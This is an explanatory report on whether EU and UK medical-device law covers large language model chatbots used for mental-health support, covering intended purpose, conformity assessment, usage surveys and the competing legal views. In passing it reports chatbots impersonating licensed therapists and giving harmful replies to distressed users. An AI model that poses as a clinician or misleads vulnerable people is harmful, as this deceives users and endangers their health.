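# Medical-device regulation and large language models used for mental-health support: what EU and UK classification and conformity assessment would and would not capture

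## How medical-device law treats software, and how chatbots came to be used for distress

Medical-device regulation is the law on products, other than medicines, that companies sell for a medical purpose, from bandages and pacemakers to programs that read X-rays. The main European Union law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually shortened to the EU MDR. Great Britain has older rules, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (the UK MDR), which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Both apply to software. A program that is a device in its own right, rather than part of a physical one, is called software as a medical device.

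Most chatbots are not currently regulated as medical devices. They run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies, and their makers offer them for conversation or general help. Yet many people now talk to them about panic, grief, insomnia or thoughts of suicide. Whether device law covers this use depends first on how it defines a device.

### What makes software a medical device

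Article 2 of the EU MDR defines a medical device as any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. The definition excludes products that work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, but this exclusion does not apply to chatbots.

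The UK MDR has nearly the same list, reprinted in MHRA's *Register medical devices to place on the market*, but it omits the words "prediction" and "prognosis". The omission matters less than it seems to, because MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance last revised in July 2026, treats software that predicts a mental-health condition as performing a kind of diagnosis and counts conditions such as depression as disease. Digital mental health technology (DMHT) is the agency's term for any software that supports mental health or wellbeing, whether or not it is a device.

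Both definitions depend on what the manufacturer intends, which regulators judge from documents. The EU MDR defines the intended purpose as the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's own review of the clinical data. Two products with identical code could therefore be treated differently. The MHRA gives the example of a product for poor sleep. It has no medical purpose if the manufacturer restricts it to sleep problems too mild for a diagnosis and nothing else about the product indicates a medical purpose, but it has one if the manufacturer writes that the poor sleep may be part of insomnia disorder or major depressive disorder.

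There are reasons to rely on the manufacturer's stated purpose, even though doing so may seem to invite companies to evade the law by careful wording. People often put ordinary products to medical use, as when a doctor looks down a throat with the light on a phone, and it would make little sense to hold the phone company to the standards for surgical equipment. The later stages of regulation also need a stated use. Under Article 2, "performance" means a device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer has stated, and the weighing of benefit against risk concerns use for that same purpose. An assessor can examine whether an app relieves moderate depression in adults over eight weeks, but it is much harder to know what to examine if the maker has never said what the product is for.

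Under recital 19 of the EU MDR, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when used in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Recitals are part of the preamble, so they guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do. Still, anyone arguing that an ordinary chatbot is a medical device must address this one.

Under the EU MDR, a manufacturer places a device on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. Recital 21 makes clear that devices offered online to people in the Union must also comply. A free chatbot run from California would therefore be subject to the EU MDR if it had a medical purpose.

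### From a stated purpose to a product on sale

A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a medical device begins by writing down the chatbot's intended purpose. The MHRA has a form for this, on which the company states the clinical problem, the target condition, the patients, the users, when in the course of care they would use the chatbot, who should not use it and what harms it might cause. For each function, the company then describes what goes in, what the software does with it and what comes out.

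The next step is qualification, which means deciding whether the product is a device at all. For a DMHT, the MHRA asks whether it has a medical purpose and whether the software does enough with the data it receives. A product that qualifies is then classified, in rising order of risk, as Class I, IIa, IIb or III, and its class determines how much outside scrutiny it receives.

Most of the work goes into the quality management system and the technical file. The quality management system is the company's set of procedures for designing, testing, changing and correcting its product. Under recital 32 of the EU MDR, every manufacturer should have one, in proportion to the risk class and type of device. The company must also have a suitably qualified person to supervise compliance. The technical file covers the product itself, including the risk assessment, evidence of safety and effectiveness,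 usability studies, cyber security and a plan for monitoring after release.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a device meets the legal requirements. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares that it does. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation, called a notified body in the EU and an approved body in Great Britain, has to agree. According to the MHRA's *Medical devices how to comply with the legal requirements*, an approved body reviews the clinical and scientific data, the manufacturing processes and the quality management system before it issues a certificate. The MHRA designates and supervises approved bodies but does not carry out the assessment.

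The manufacturer can then affix the CE mark under EU law or the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark under British law, and register the device. The MHRA warns that registration is not a certification or endorsement and forbids manufacturers to advertise it as one. Registration with the MHRA costs £300 a year for each category of device.

After release, the manufacturer must carry out post-market surveillance, which includes collecting and reviewing experience with the device, correcting faults and reporting serious incidents. Each time the product changes, the manufacturer must also update the file and reassess whether the product qualifies as a medical device and in which class.

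At least one mental-health chatbot has gone through conformity assessment. In January 2023 the London company Limbic obtained a Class IIa UKCA certificate for Limbic Access, as Bdaily reported in *Health tech startup achieves world-first certification for AI mental health chatbot* (2023). Limbic Access supports people who refer themselves to NHS talking therapies and predicts which disorder they may have, with a reported accuracy of 93%. The certificate covers an assessment tool with a defined place in a clinical service, not open-ended conversation.

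### Great Britain, Northern Ireland and the app stores

The United Kingdom has two device regimes. England, Wales and Scotland follow the UK MDR, which implemented a group of older EU directives, including the 1993 directive on general devices. The EU has since replaced those directives with the EU MDR. It never became law in England, Wales or Scotland because it began to apply on 26 May 2021, after the post-Brexit transition period had ended. Northern Ireland kept its access to the EU single market and follows the EU MDR.

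According to the MHRA's *Regulating medical devices in the UK*, a device needs a CE mark for Northern Ireland, and neither Northern Ireland nor the EU recognises the UKCA mark. Great Britain accepts devices with a CE mark under the EU MDR until 30 June 2030. In 2026 the MHRA consulted on accepting CE marks indefinitely, since about 90% of the medical devices in use in Great Britain carry one.

It is harder to limit an app to Great Britain than a physical device such as a wheelchair, because many app stores offer developers a single "UK" market that includes Northern Ireland. The MHRA concludes that a device released through such a store has to comply with both Great Britain's rules and the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland. In practice, the EU rules determine what the manufacturer has to do, because a CE mark under the EU MDR is currently accepted throughout the UK, whereas a UKCA mark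 is not, and because the EU rules tend to put software in a higher class.

The manufacturer also has to register twice, with the MHRA for Great Britain and, since 28 May 2026, with EUDAMED, the EU's device database, for Northern Ireland. An American company would need a "UK Responsible Person" to act for it in Great Britain and an authorised representative based in the EU or Northern Ireland. App stores may acquire duties too. The law firm Matheson, in *App Stores may be Subject to EU Medical Device Regulatory Frameworks* (2025), reads EU guidance of June 2025 as bringing them within the device framework alongside the developers.

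### Four products and their manufacturers

Chatbots that deal with distress are much older than large language models. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Woebot, a purpose-built mental-health chatbot, appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Its maker also developed an eight-week treatment for postpartum depression, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave that treatment a designation meant to speed up promising devices. HLTH (2025) reported that the company would retire the Woebot app on 30 June 2025. By then people were also talking about their distress with general-purpose chatbots, which had not been designed for that use.

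Four kinds of product cover most of what people now use, and the differences between them lie mainly in what their makers claim.

A therapy app is a chatbot offered to treat or help manage a mental-health condition. For example, it might guide adults with depression through cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that aims to change habits of thought and action. The maker states that the app has a medical purpose.

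A wellbeing chatbot is meant to help with stress, mood or sleep, and its maker does not claim that it treats illness. One example is Ash, which its developer, Slingshot AI, described in slides on the FDA's website as a "consumer wellbeing app" for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". Slingshot AI also advertised "the first foundation model for psychology" in those slides.

A companion app offers conversation, friendship or romance, often with an invented character that remembers the user. Its marketing need not mention health. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is for any task, and the same person may use it for recipes, tax questions and conversations about despair.

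Someone who lies awake worrying could type the same sentence into all four and get much the same answer. The answers might even come from the same underlying model, because many app makers rent a model from one of the large AI developers. Article 2 of the EU MDR defines the manufacturer as the person who makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A small company that builds a therapy app on somebody else's model is therefore the manufacturer. It states the purpose, keeps the technical file and answers to the notified body. The model's developer is a supplier and, as long as it makes no medical claim for the model, is not the manufacturer of a medical device. The UK MDR leads to the same result, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who assigns a ready-made product its purpose as a device in order to sell it under their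 own name.

If a general-purpose assistant were a device, its developer would be the manufacturer, because the developer sells it under its own brand.

### How many people use chatbots this way

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, announced a scheme for testing how to regulate AI products for mental health. The announcement, MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), cited "recent research" that 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and said that some of these chatbots may be subject to device regulation and others may not.

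The figure and its wording come from a poll published in the charity Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Censuswide surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 27 October and 3 November 2025, so the figure was already a year old when the regulators used it. It combines the answers "yes, regularly" and "yes, occasionally", so someone who tried a chatbot twice counts the same as someone who uses one every night. Use peaked at 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and fell to 15% among those aged 55 and over. Men (42%) reported use more often than women (33%).

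Of the people who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 66% had used a general-purpose one and only 29% a dedicated platform such as Wysa or Woebot. This may be the more important finding for device law.

Two-thirds of the users in Mental Health UK's poll found the chatbot beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Roughly 740 users answered, so the 9% is fewer than 70 people. They were judging cause and effect for themselves, there was no comparison group, and a few careless answers can badly distort the figure for a rare experience. The harms deserve investigation, but the poll can't establish how often chatbots cause them.

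Other surveys give rougher estimates of use. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, also surveyed 2,000 UK adults. According to a second-hand account, AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*, one in three used AI for emotional support or social interaction, but only one in 25 did so daily. In Germany, 65% of people aged 16 to 39 had discussed their own mental-health problems with a major chatbot, mostly ChatGPT, according to EAAD's *One in three younger people with depression uses AI*.

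*Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports a YouGov survey for Counselling Directory in which 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot to talk about their mental health. That leaves 41%, so the 37% figure for past use would fit only if nearly everyone willing to try a chatbot had already done so. The results more likely differ because the questions were worded differently. "Supporting your wellbeing" can mean asking for a breathing exercise, while "talking about your mental health" sounds like confiding in someone. The 37% is probably best read as an upper figure for a fairly broad kind of use, not as the share of adults who treat a chatbot as a therapist.

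Two surveys from July 2026 asked whether people were using AI in place of other mental-health support. A Yonder Data Solutions poll for the charity Mind, published in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), found that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the previous 12 months had done so instead of seeking formal support such as talking therapies. The annual survey by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), reported in *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, found that 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health. For 20%, that person was a therapist.

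Scarce services, the usual explanation for why people turn to chatbots when distressed, account for only part of this use. Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026) reports that one in five adults in England has a common mental-health condition and that only about half of people with such problems receive treatment, mostly medication. But among the people in Mind's survey who had chosen a chatbot over formal support, 18% said they could not get that support, while 31% said they preferred the AI. Shorter waiting lists would therefore not move all of these users to formal services.

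The companies' own figures are far larger but less specific to distress. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure includes people asking about rashes and diets as well as depression.

### Why these products fit the system badly

In February 2026 the MHRA brought together people from industry, the NHS, universities and patient groups to discuss language models in healthcare. The resulting report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, is not MHRA policy, but it describes, in a regulator's terms, the problems these models raise.

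Chatbots that people use for distress often have no stated medical purpose. The maker of a general-purpose assistant offers it for general use, and the maker of a companion app may never mention health in any document a regulator would read. The MHRA report notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output, especially without safeguards. A companion app can deliver something very like a therapy session even if nobody at the company planned for it to do so.

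Users choose the medical use themselves. Device regulators have long known about "off-label" use, meaning use outside the manufacturer's stated purpose. In a hospital, a trained clinician usually makes that choice and can watch what follows, but a chatbot user may be making it alone and in distress. Participants in the workshop doubted that lay users would know the limits of a product's tested use or notice when it went beyond them. They suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors", but someone who has turned to a chatbot instead of a GP has no clinician nearby to notice a problem.

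A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions even when it has not been changed, and developers also replace and retrain their models often. An assessment of a therapy app therefore covers only how the app behaved at the time. If the model belongs to another company, the app's manufacturer may have little control over when a new version is released or how it will respond to a user who mentions suicide, but the manufacturer remains legally responsible for that response.

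## The view that chatbots acting as therapists are already medical devices

Some researchers and lawyers argue that many of these chatbots are already medical devices in law because they behave like therapists, whatever their makers call them. In their view, a company that offers one without a conformity assessment is breaking the law, and regulators should act. The main academic source of this view is the group around Stephen Gilbert, professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden.

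### From medical advice to therapy

In 2023 Gilbert, Harvey, Melvin and colleagues published *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* in *Nature Medicine*. According to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots*, they argued mainly that chatbots were unsafe because they often gave convincing but wrong answers, and nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of what they told a patient. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that almost every medical use of a language model needs regulatory control in both the EU and the United States.

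They argued in the summary of an October 2023 talk, Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), that a language model legally becomes a medical device when it is used in medical decision making. The summary mentions people seeking "therapy-like support on mental health issues". They did not want to keep language models out of medicine, and advised developers to name a specific purpose, work to the standard of the matching risk class, restrict what users can ask and what the model can answer, and manage quality throughout.

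The complaint about chatbots' errors has become dated faster than the legal claim that they are medical devices. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The new GPT-5 model met OpenAI's own standard for a good reply in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. But accuracy does not decide whether a product is a medical device, and a clinical thermometer is a device even if it always reads correctly.

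In 2023, a Hamburg law firm made a similar argument in an open letter to BfArM, Germany's federal institute for drugs and medical devices. The firm said that ChatGPT fell under device law and asked BfArM to limit its use in medicine. BfArM replied that manufacturers are responsible for conformity and that the German federal states monitor compliance, according to Clifford Chance's *Is ChatGPT a medical device?* (2023).

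Yannick Frost, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, agreed with the letter about what ChatGPT does. A user who describes flu-like symptoms can get the name of a medicine and a dose adjusted to body weight, which is more than an online library provides. But Frost thought the manufacturer's purpose took priority, and OpenAI had not designated ChatGPT as a medical device. He wanted a quick clarification and pointed to Article 4 of the EU MDR, which lets the European Commission decide whether a product is a device.

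By August 2024 Gilbert was calling for better methods of evaluating these products and for enforcement against clear cases of unsafe apps (TU Dresden, 2024). *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, a paper by his group, describes one such case. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads, offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and posed as a specialist. When a tester described chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, it suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a clot in the lung. In another test message, the writer said that her sister had died of cancer and that she doubted she could go on. The physicians who assessed the reply judged that it failed to address her mental health.

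That app was easy to classify as a medical device because its maker claimed a medical purpose. Yet the group found no evidence that authorities in the EU or the United States had enforced the rules against any unapproved health app built on a language model. One argument against Gilbert's position is that regulators would have acted against general-purpose chatbots if these were devices, but this argument is weaker given that they had not acted against an app presented as a doctor either.

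The law firm Steptoe reports that in 2026 the FDA cleared the first patient app that uses a language model. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose of a medicine, and the model only handles the conversation. This is close to the restricted design that Gilbert and colleagues had recommended. None of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised was for mental health.

### The therapy bot as a "medically regulated duck"

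In December 2025 Max Ostermann, Gilbert and three colleagues applied the argument to therapy in *npj Digital Medicine*. They concluded that a chatbot acting as a therapist is already a medical device, calling it a "medically regulated duck" after the saying about things that walk and talk like a duck.

TU Dresden's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025) describes researchers' concerns about chatbots that, without approval, give therapy-like guidance or impersonate licensed clinicians. A simple prompt or setting can turn a general-purpose model into a personal, humanlike character, so the model need not have been designed for either behaviour. The researchers distinguish such characters from approved therapeutic chatbots that a company has developed and tested expressly for clinical use.

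*Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* gives an example of impersonation found through a quick web search. A character on the companion platform Character.AI claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999 and had trained in cognitive behavioural therapy and EMDR, a treatment for trauma that uses guided eye movements. A small notice at the bottom told users to treat everything the character said as fiction.

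Professional titles are also common among the custom versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's GPT store. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* identified more than 1,000 health-related ones, in fields including psychology, and over half had a professional title in their name or description. The ten most popular accounted for over 300,000 of the roughly 360,000 conversations, so a regulator could have reached most of the use by dealing with only those ten.

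Ostermann and colleagues want regulators to treat models with therapy-like functions as medical devices because of the risk to users. International reports have linked intensive conversations with chatbots to mental-health crises, and young people and those who are already unwell may form strong attachments. F. Gerrik Verhees, a psychiatrist and co-author, adds that clinicians see language shape their patients' mental health, and that AI characters use the same language to simulate trust and connection. His point is perhaps the best reason to compare a chatbot with a device rather than with a book, because in talking therapy the conversation is the treatment, and a chatbot writes its side of the conversation for one particular person.

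For models with therapy-like functions, the authors call for clear safety standards, transparent behaviour and continuous monitoring. They also recommend safeguards for any language model that people may use for their mental health:

- The chatbot should state clearly that it is not an approved mental-health tool.
- It should not impersonate a therapist, and should keep to basic, non-medical information.
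- It should recognise when someone needs professional support and direct them to it.
- Developers and others should be able to check all this repeatedly with simple, open-access tests.

In a companion article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Mindy Nunez Duffourc, Verhees and Gilbert discuss AI characters more broadly. In the two articles, the team calls for robust age verification, protections suited to each age group and a mandatory risk assessment before release. The EU AI Act requires users to be told that they are talking to a machine, but the team considers this too weak to protect vulnerable people. It also proposes linking any chatbot that remembers its users to a "Guardian Angel", an independent AI system that would warn of dangerous patterns in a conversation and point the user to help. By the team's reasoning, a Guardian Angel that detects signs of psychosis in individual users might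 itself need approval as a medical device.

Under the safeguards, a company can lawfully either seek approval for a chatbot that provides therapy or keep the chatbot from doing so. This also explains why the authors ask for a disclaimer even though their argument gives disclaimers little weight, since they want the disclaimer to be true.

### Present law and proposed law

The argument has three premises: device law protects patients from what a product does; a provider that knows people use its model for therapy, and tunes the model for it, has adopted that use; and a disclaimer should not count when the product's behaviour contradicts it.

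Few people would dispute that the law aims to protect patients from what products do. A program's behaviour is also part of the existing test. Under EU guidance, as Frost explained, it matters whether software does more than store and retrieve information and whether it serves an individual patient. But these criteria apply in addition to the manufacturer's purpose, so a rule that behaviour alone makes a product a device would change the law. Even Zavaleta-Monestel, Herrera-Jiménez and Millán González (2026), who want safety duties to follow from function and foreseeable use in *Mental Health Innovation Is Scaling Faster Than Accountability*, do not think that every product resembling care is, or automatically should be, a medical device.

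The premise about knowledge and tuning is more plausible as a reading of present law. OpenAI knows how people use ChatGPT. It estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, 0.15% is more than a million people a week. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI work on such conversations, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's answers, and OpenAI then trained the model to respond better. It published a sample reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply includes a statement that no outside force can do this, a calming exercise of naming things the user can see, touch and hear, and a suggestion to talk to a professional or a trusted friend.

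The MHRA's wording also helps the argument. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the agency wrote that models "adapted, modified or directed toward specifically medical purposes" are likely to qualify as devices. Clinician-written replies for users with psychosis look like that kind of adaptation.

OpenAI could answer that it adapted the model for safety, not treatment. It describes the aims as recognising distress, calming the conversation and guiding people towards professional care. A school could train its receptionists to do the same without becoming a clinic. The MHRA wrote that a model is unlikely to qualify if it is directed only toward general purposes and its developer makes no medical claim. OpenAI does claim that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" for people to process their feelings, but that is hardly a claim to treat depression. The premise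 is therefore arguable under present law, and it is stronger for a model trained to deliver a course of therapy than for one trained to refer people to other help.

If a company advertises relief from depression but disclaims any medical purpose in its terms of service, the advertising is evidence against the disclaimer. If only the chatbot's replies contradict the disclaimer, the law is much less clear. The Austrian law firm DORDA asserts in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* that EU guidance derives the purpose from actual behaviour and that a disclaimer offers no protection. But DORDA quotes no guidance to that effect, and the EU MDR's definition of intended purpose refers to what the manufacturer writes and states.

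Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, also worry about chatbots that work as a first point of contact for health care, but they disagree with this reading of the law. They conclude that manufacturers can avoid the EU MDR through disclaimers and product descriptions. They therefore propose that software which processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised health guidance should be presumed to have a medical purpose unless its manufacturer shows otherwise. There would be little need for such a presumption if a chatbot's behaviour already overrode a disclaimer. How far courts and regulators can infer a purpose that the manufacturer denies is a separate question, but the premise that behaviour overrides a disclaimer is currently mostly a proposal for reform.

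### The American argument about ChatGPT Health

In the United States, Martin (2026) and Alex Peile make a similar argument about ChatGPT Health in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026, but not in Europe. Users can upload their health records and ask for help with test results or with preparing for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

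American law also defines a device by its intended use, but the FDA may look beyond the label for evidence of intent, such as the product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. Martin and Peile argue that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their health and that many will use the new product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has built no guardrails against this, they regard the absence as an intentional design feature. One function with a diagnostic purpose would be enough to give the FDA authority, even if the rest of the product only supported a healthy lifestyle.

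OpenAI's knowledge that people use a product for an unapproved purpose would probably not be enough to show that it intended that use. Under the FDA's 2021 revision of its definition of intended use, a company's awareness alone is generally not sufficient evidence of intent, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). The case against ChatGPT Health therefore depends on the product's design. That case is easier to make than one against ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI built and named a separate product for health. The same argument does not apply directly in Europe, where the statutory definition of intended purpose has no general clause admitting design or circumstances as evidence.

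### Foreseeable use and intended use

The main objection is that a company can foresee a use without intending it. The EU MDR distinguishes between the two. Under its safety requirements, which apply only to products that are devices, manufacturers must assess the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If every foreseeable use were an intended one, the second phrase would be redundant. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik note that the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that device law applies only when the manufacturer specifically intends a medical purpose.

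Supporters of this view can reply that a chatbot's provider has far more control than most sellers. The provider can study the conversations, retrain the model within weeks and block a whole category of replies, whereas the publisher of a book about depression cannot see who reads it or change the text for a reader in crisis. Martin and Peile therefore treat missing guardrails as a choice, and a company that does not want to make a medical device can avoid doing so by adopting the safeguards from Ostermann and colleagues. A company that sees people using its chatbot for therapy, could prevent it and instead improves the product for that use has done more than foresee the use.

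This reply works well against a companion app that promotes therapist characters or a wellbeing chatbot whose advertising hints at treatment, but less well against a general-purpose assistant, the kind that two-thirds of the users in Mental Health UK's poll had turned to. Failing to prevent a use is not the same as intending it, and it is hard to say what counts as "basic, non-medical information" in a conversation about grief or loneliness.

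If training a model to handle distress counts as adopting the use, a company could also reduce its legal risk by not training the model for distress or measuring how it responds. The argument from missing guardrails would avoid this problem because it would apply to that company too. But it would make almost any capable chatbot a device unless the chatbot declined to discuss symptoms and treatment, and some of the people it turned away would have nobody else to ask.

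## The view that general-purpose models should stay outside device law

Supporters of the opposing view would apply device law only to chatbots that companies sell for a medical purpose, not to the general-purpose assistants that most people use. They accept that people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but think a law that made it a device for that reason would also cover much harmless software and leave some of those people with no help. UK officials broadly take this view today.

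### The official position in the UK

The MHRA took this position in a blog post on 3 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, saying that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claim for it. On this view, how people use the model does not affect whether it is a device.

The post makes no exception for companies that might find compliance hard. The MHRA expected many open-source models to count as "software of unknown provenance" once another company built them into a device. That company might lack the development records that the usual software standards require, but the MHRA insisted that the company's product would still have to comply. Such a company may therefore be competing for users with the model's own developer, which has none of these obligations.

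Ministers have since gone further than the MHRA. In *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to the House of Lords, Merron (2025) said that publicly available AI applications "not deployed by the NHS" are not regulated as medical technologies and may give incorrect or harmful information. Zubir Ahmed, another health minister, repeated the point in *Mental Health* (2026), naming ChatGPT and Character AI, and in *Mental Health Services* (2026), naming ChatGPT and Google Gemini. He also said that his department had not estimated how many chatbots offer mental-health advice.

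The ministers' answers are better read as a description of current practice than as a legal test. Under the UK MDR, whether a product is a device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, not on whether the NHS has deployed it. A therapy app sold directly to the public is therefore a device if its maker says that it treats depression.

The MHRA's own later statements stay closer to the 2023 post. Its 2026 advice to the public, summarised in NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, lists products that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental-health condition as examples of devices. In November 2026 the MHRA said that only some of these chatbots may fall under device law, which is consistent with the earlier post but less reassuring to developers than "unlikely" was.

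### Why recital 19 leaves general software out

Recital 19 of the EU MDR similarly excludes general-purpose and wellbeing software. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, gives examples of wellbeing software: apps that explain training exercises, offer nutrition tips, or store the user's weight or pulse.

The exclusion has a practical purpose. Without it, any product could become a device once enough people used it for a medical purpose. The publisher of a self-help book on panic attacks would then need to do a clinical evaluation, as would the makers of a search engine that returns pages about insomnia or a notes app in which people record their moods on a therapist's advice. Notified bodies would have to spend time assessing such products. The companies could not prevent the medical use, and most would not know about it.

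An assessor would also have difficulty deciding what to test. In its post, the MHRA calls it a core requirement that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use, but an assistant that also writes code and plans holidays has no normal conditions of use in that sense.

OpenAI's experience suggests that it would be hard to regulate only the part of an assistant that deals with health, because that part has no clear boundary. In early 2026 the company gave a limited group of users a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that over 70% of these users' health conversations took place outside it, because the questions came up while people were doing something else, such as planning meals. Distress probably comes up during other tasks too. For example, someone who asks for help with a resignation letter may say a few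 messages later that they can't get out of bed.

The comparison with books and diaries is weaker than it looks, however. Ebers explains that wellbeing apps are excluded because they pass on information without deciding anything specific about a disease. That reasoning fits a step counter, but not a chatbot that reads a user's account of three weeks of low mood and replies that it sounds like depression.

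The comparison shows that use alone is a bad test of what device law should cover. But lawmakers could write a rule for software that gives individual replies about a person's symptoms, which would keep books, diaries and most search engine functions outside device law. Ebers also sees a drawback in the present exclusion, since no other EU regulation specifically protects users of wellbeing apps.

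### The argument from access

Makers of mental-health chatbots have long defended them as help for people who cannot get a therapist. Boyle (2021), in *Woebot mental health app establishes therapeutic bond with users*, reports that Woebot's maker wanted a "radically accessible" option for people who could not find or afford a psychologist. Slingshot AI made the same case when it launched Ash. According to eMHIC's *Ash*, the company cited long waits, limited insurance cover and a shortage of providers, with one provider for every 10,000 people seeking care in 2023.

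In Britain, where the NHS offers talking therapies free of charge, waiting is a bigger obstacle than insurance. A general-purpose assistant is available at any hour, usually costs nothing and needs no referral. If conformity assessment led its developer to charge for it, restrict it or withdraw it, people with no alternative would be harmed most.

Those who are worst off do seem to use chatbots more. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study which found that a quarter of students had turned to chatbots for such help, and that those with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on them. Only about 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had done so, but Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young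 people.

These findings support both sides of the argument, because the people who would lose most from a restriction are also those whom a bad reply could hurt most.

It is harder to say how many users would otherwise have no support. The research Sandle describes suggests that adolescents use chatbots alongside other sources of help rather than in place of them. In Ireland, Kitson (2026), in *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice*, reports an insurer's survey in which 61% of respondents had used AI for mental-health advice and 45% had visited a mental-health professional. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 16% and 55% of respondents had used AI and never seen a professional. Mind's survey gives a better idea of the group for whom the access argument is strongest. A substantial minority of those who chose a chatbot over formal support, 18%, said they could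 not get that support.

Many other users already have a therapist. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, who had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. Of these practitioners, 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight. BACP's *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health* reports that 28% of therapists had noticed clients receiving unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT. Therapists hear about the conversations that went badly and have some professional interest, so neither poll measures how often chatbots do harm. But both are evidence against assuming that the typical user has no other source of help.

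The access argument also depends on chatbots helping users, which is a question for clinical trials, and on regulation reducing access, which it need not do. Blood-pressure monitors are medical devices, and pharmacies sell them cheaply. Limbic got its assessment chatbot, Limbic Access, certified and into NHS services. Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that Limbic Access does one narrow job, and that nobody has yet shown what it would cost to certify an assistant that will discuss anything. As evidence that regulation reduces access, they cite companies that have closed products or held them back.

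### Closures and withheld launches

The best-known closure is that of Woebot's app in 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Those requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. When it did try, it found that the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

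This is good evidence that device regulation can end a product, but the regulation was American, and Darcy did not give EU or UK law as a reason. Her two complaints also call for different remedies. If authorisation costs too much for a small company, a lighter procedure or an exemption might help. If the regulator has not said how to test a language model, it can publish guidance without removing any product from device law.

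Ash is a closer fit. In January 2026 Slingshot AI told its UK users that the app would no longer be available in the country, citing concerns that it did not comply with regulations. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, adds that the UK leaves little room for products whose makers say they are for wellness and therefore not devices. Slingshot called Ash a wellbeing app, but probably weakened that position by launching it as the first AI built for therapy, after 18 months of development with clinical experts and 50,000 test users. After the withdrawal, UK users could still open ChatGPT, whose developer had not claimed it was built for therapy.

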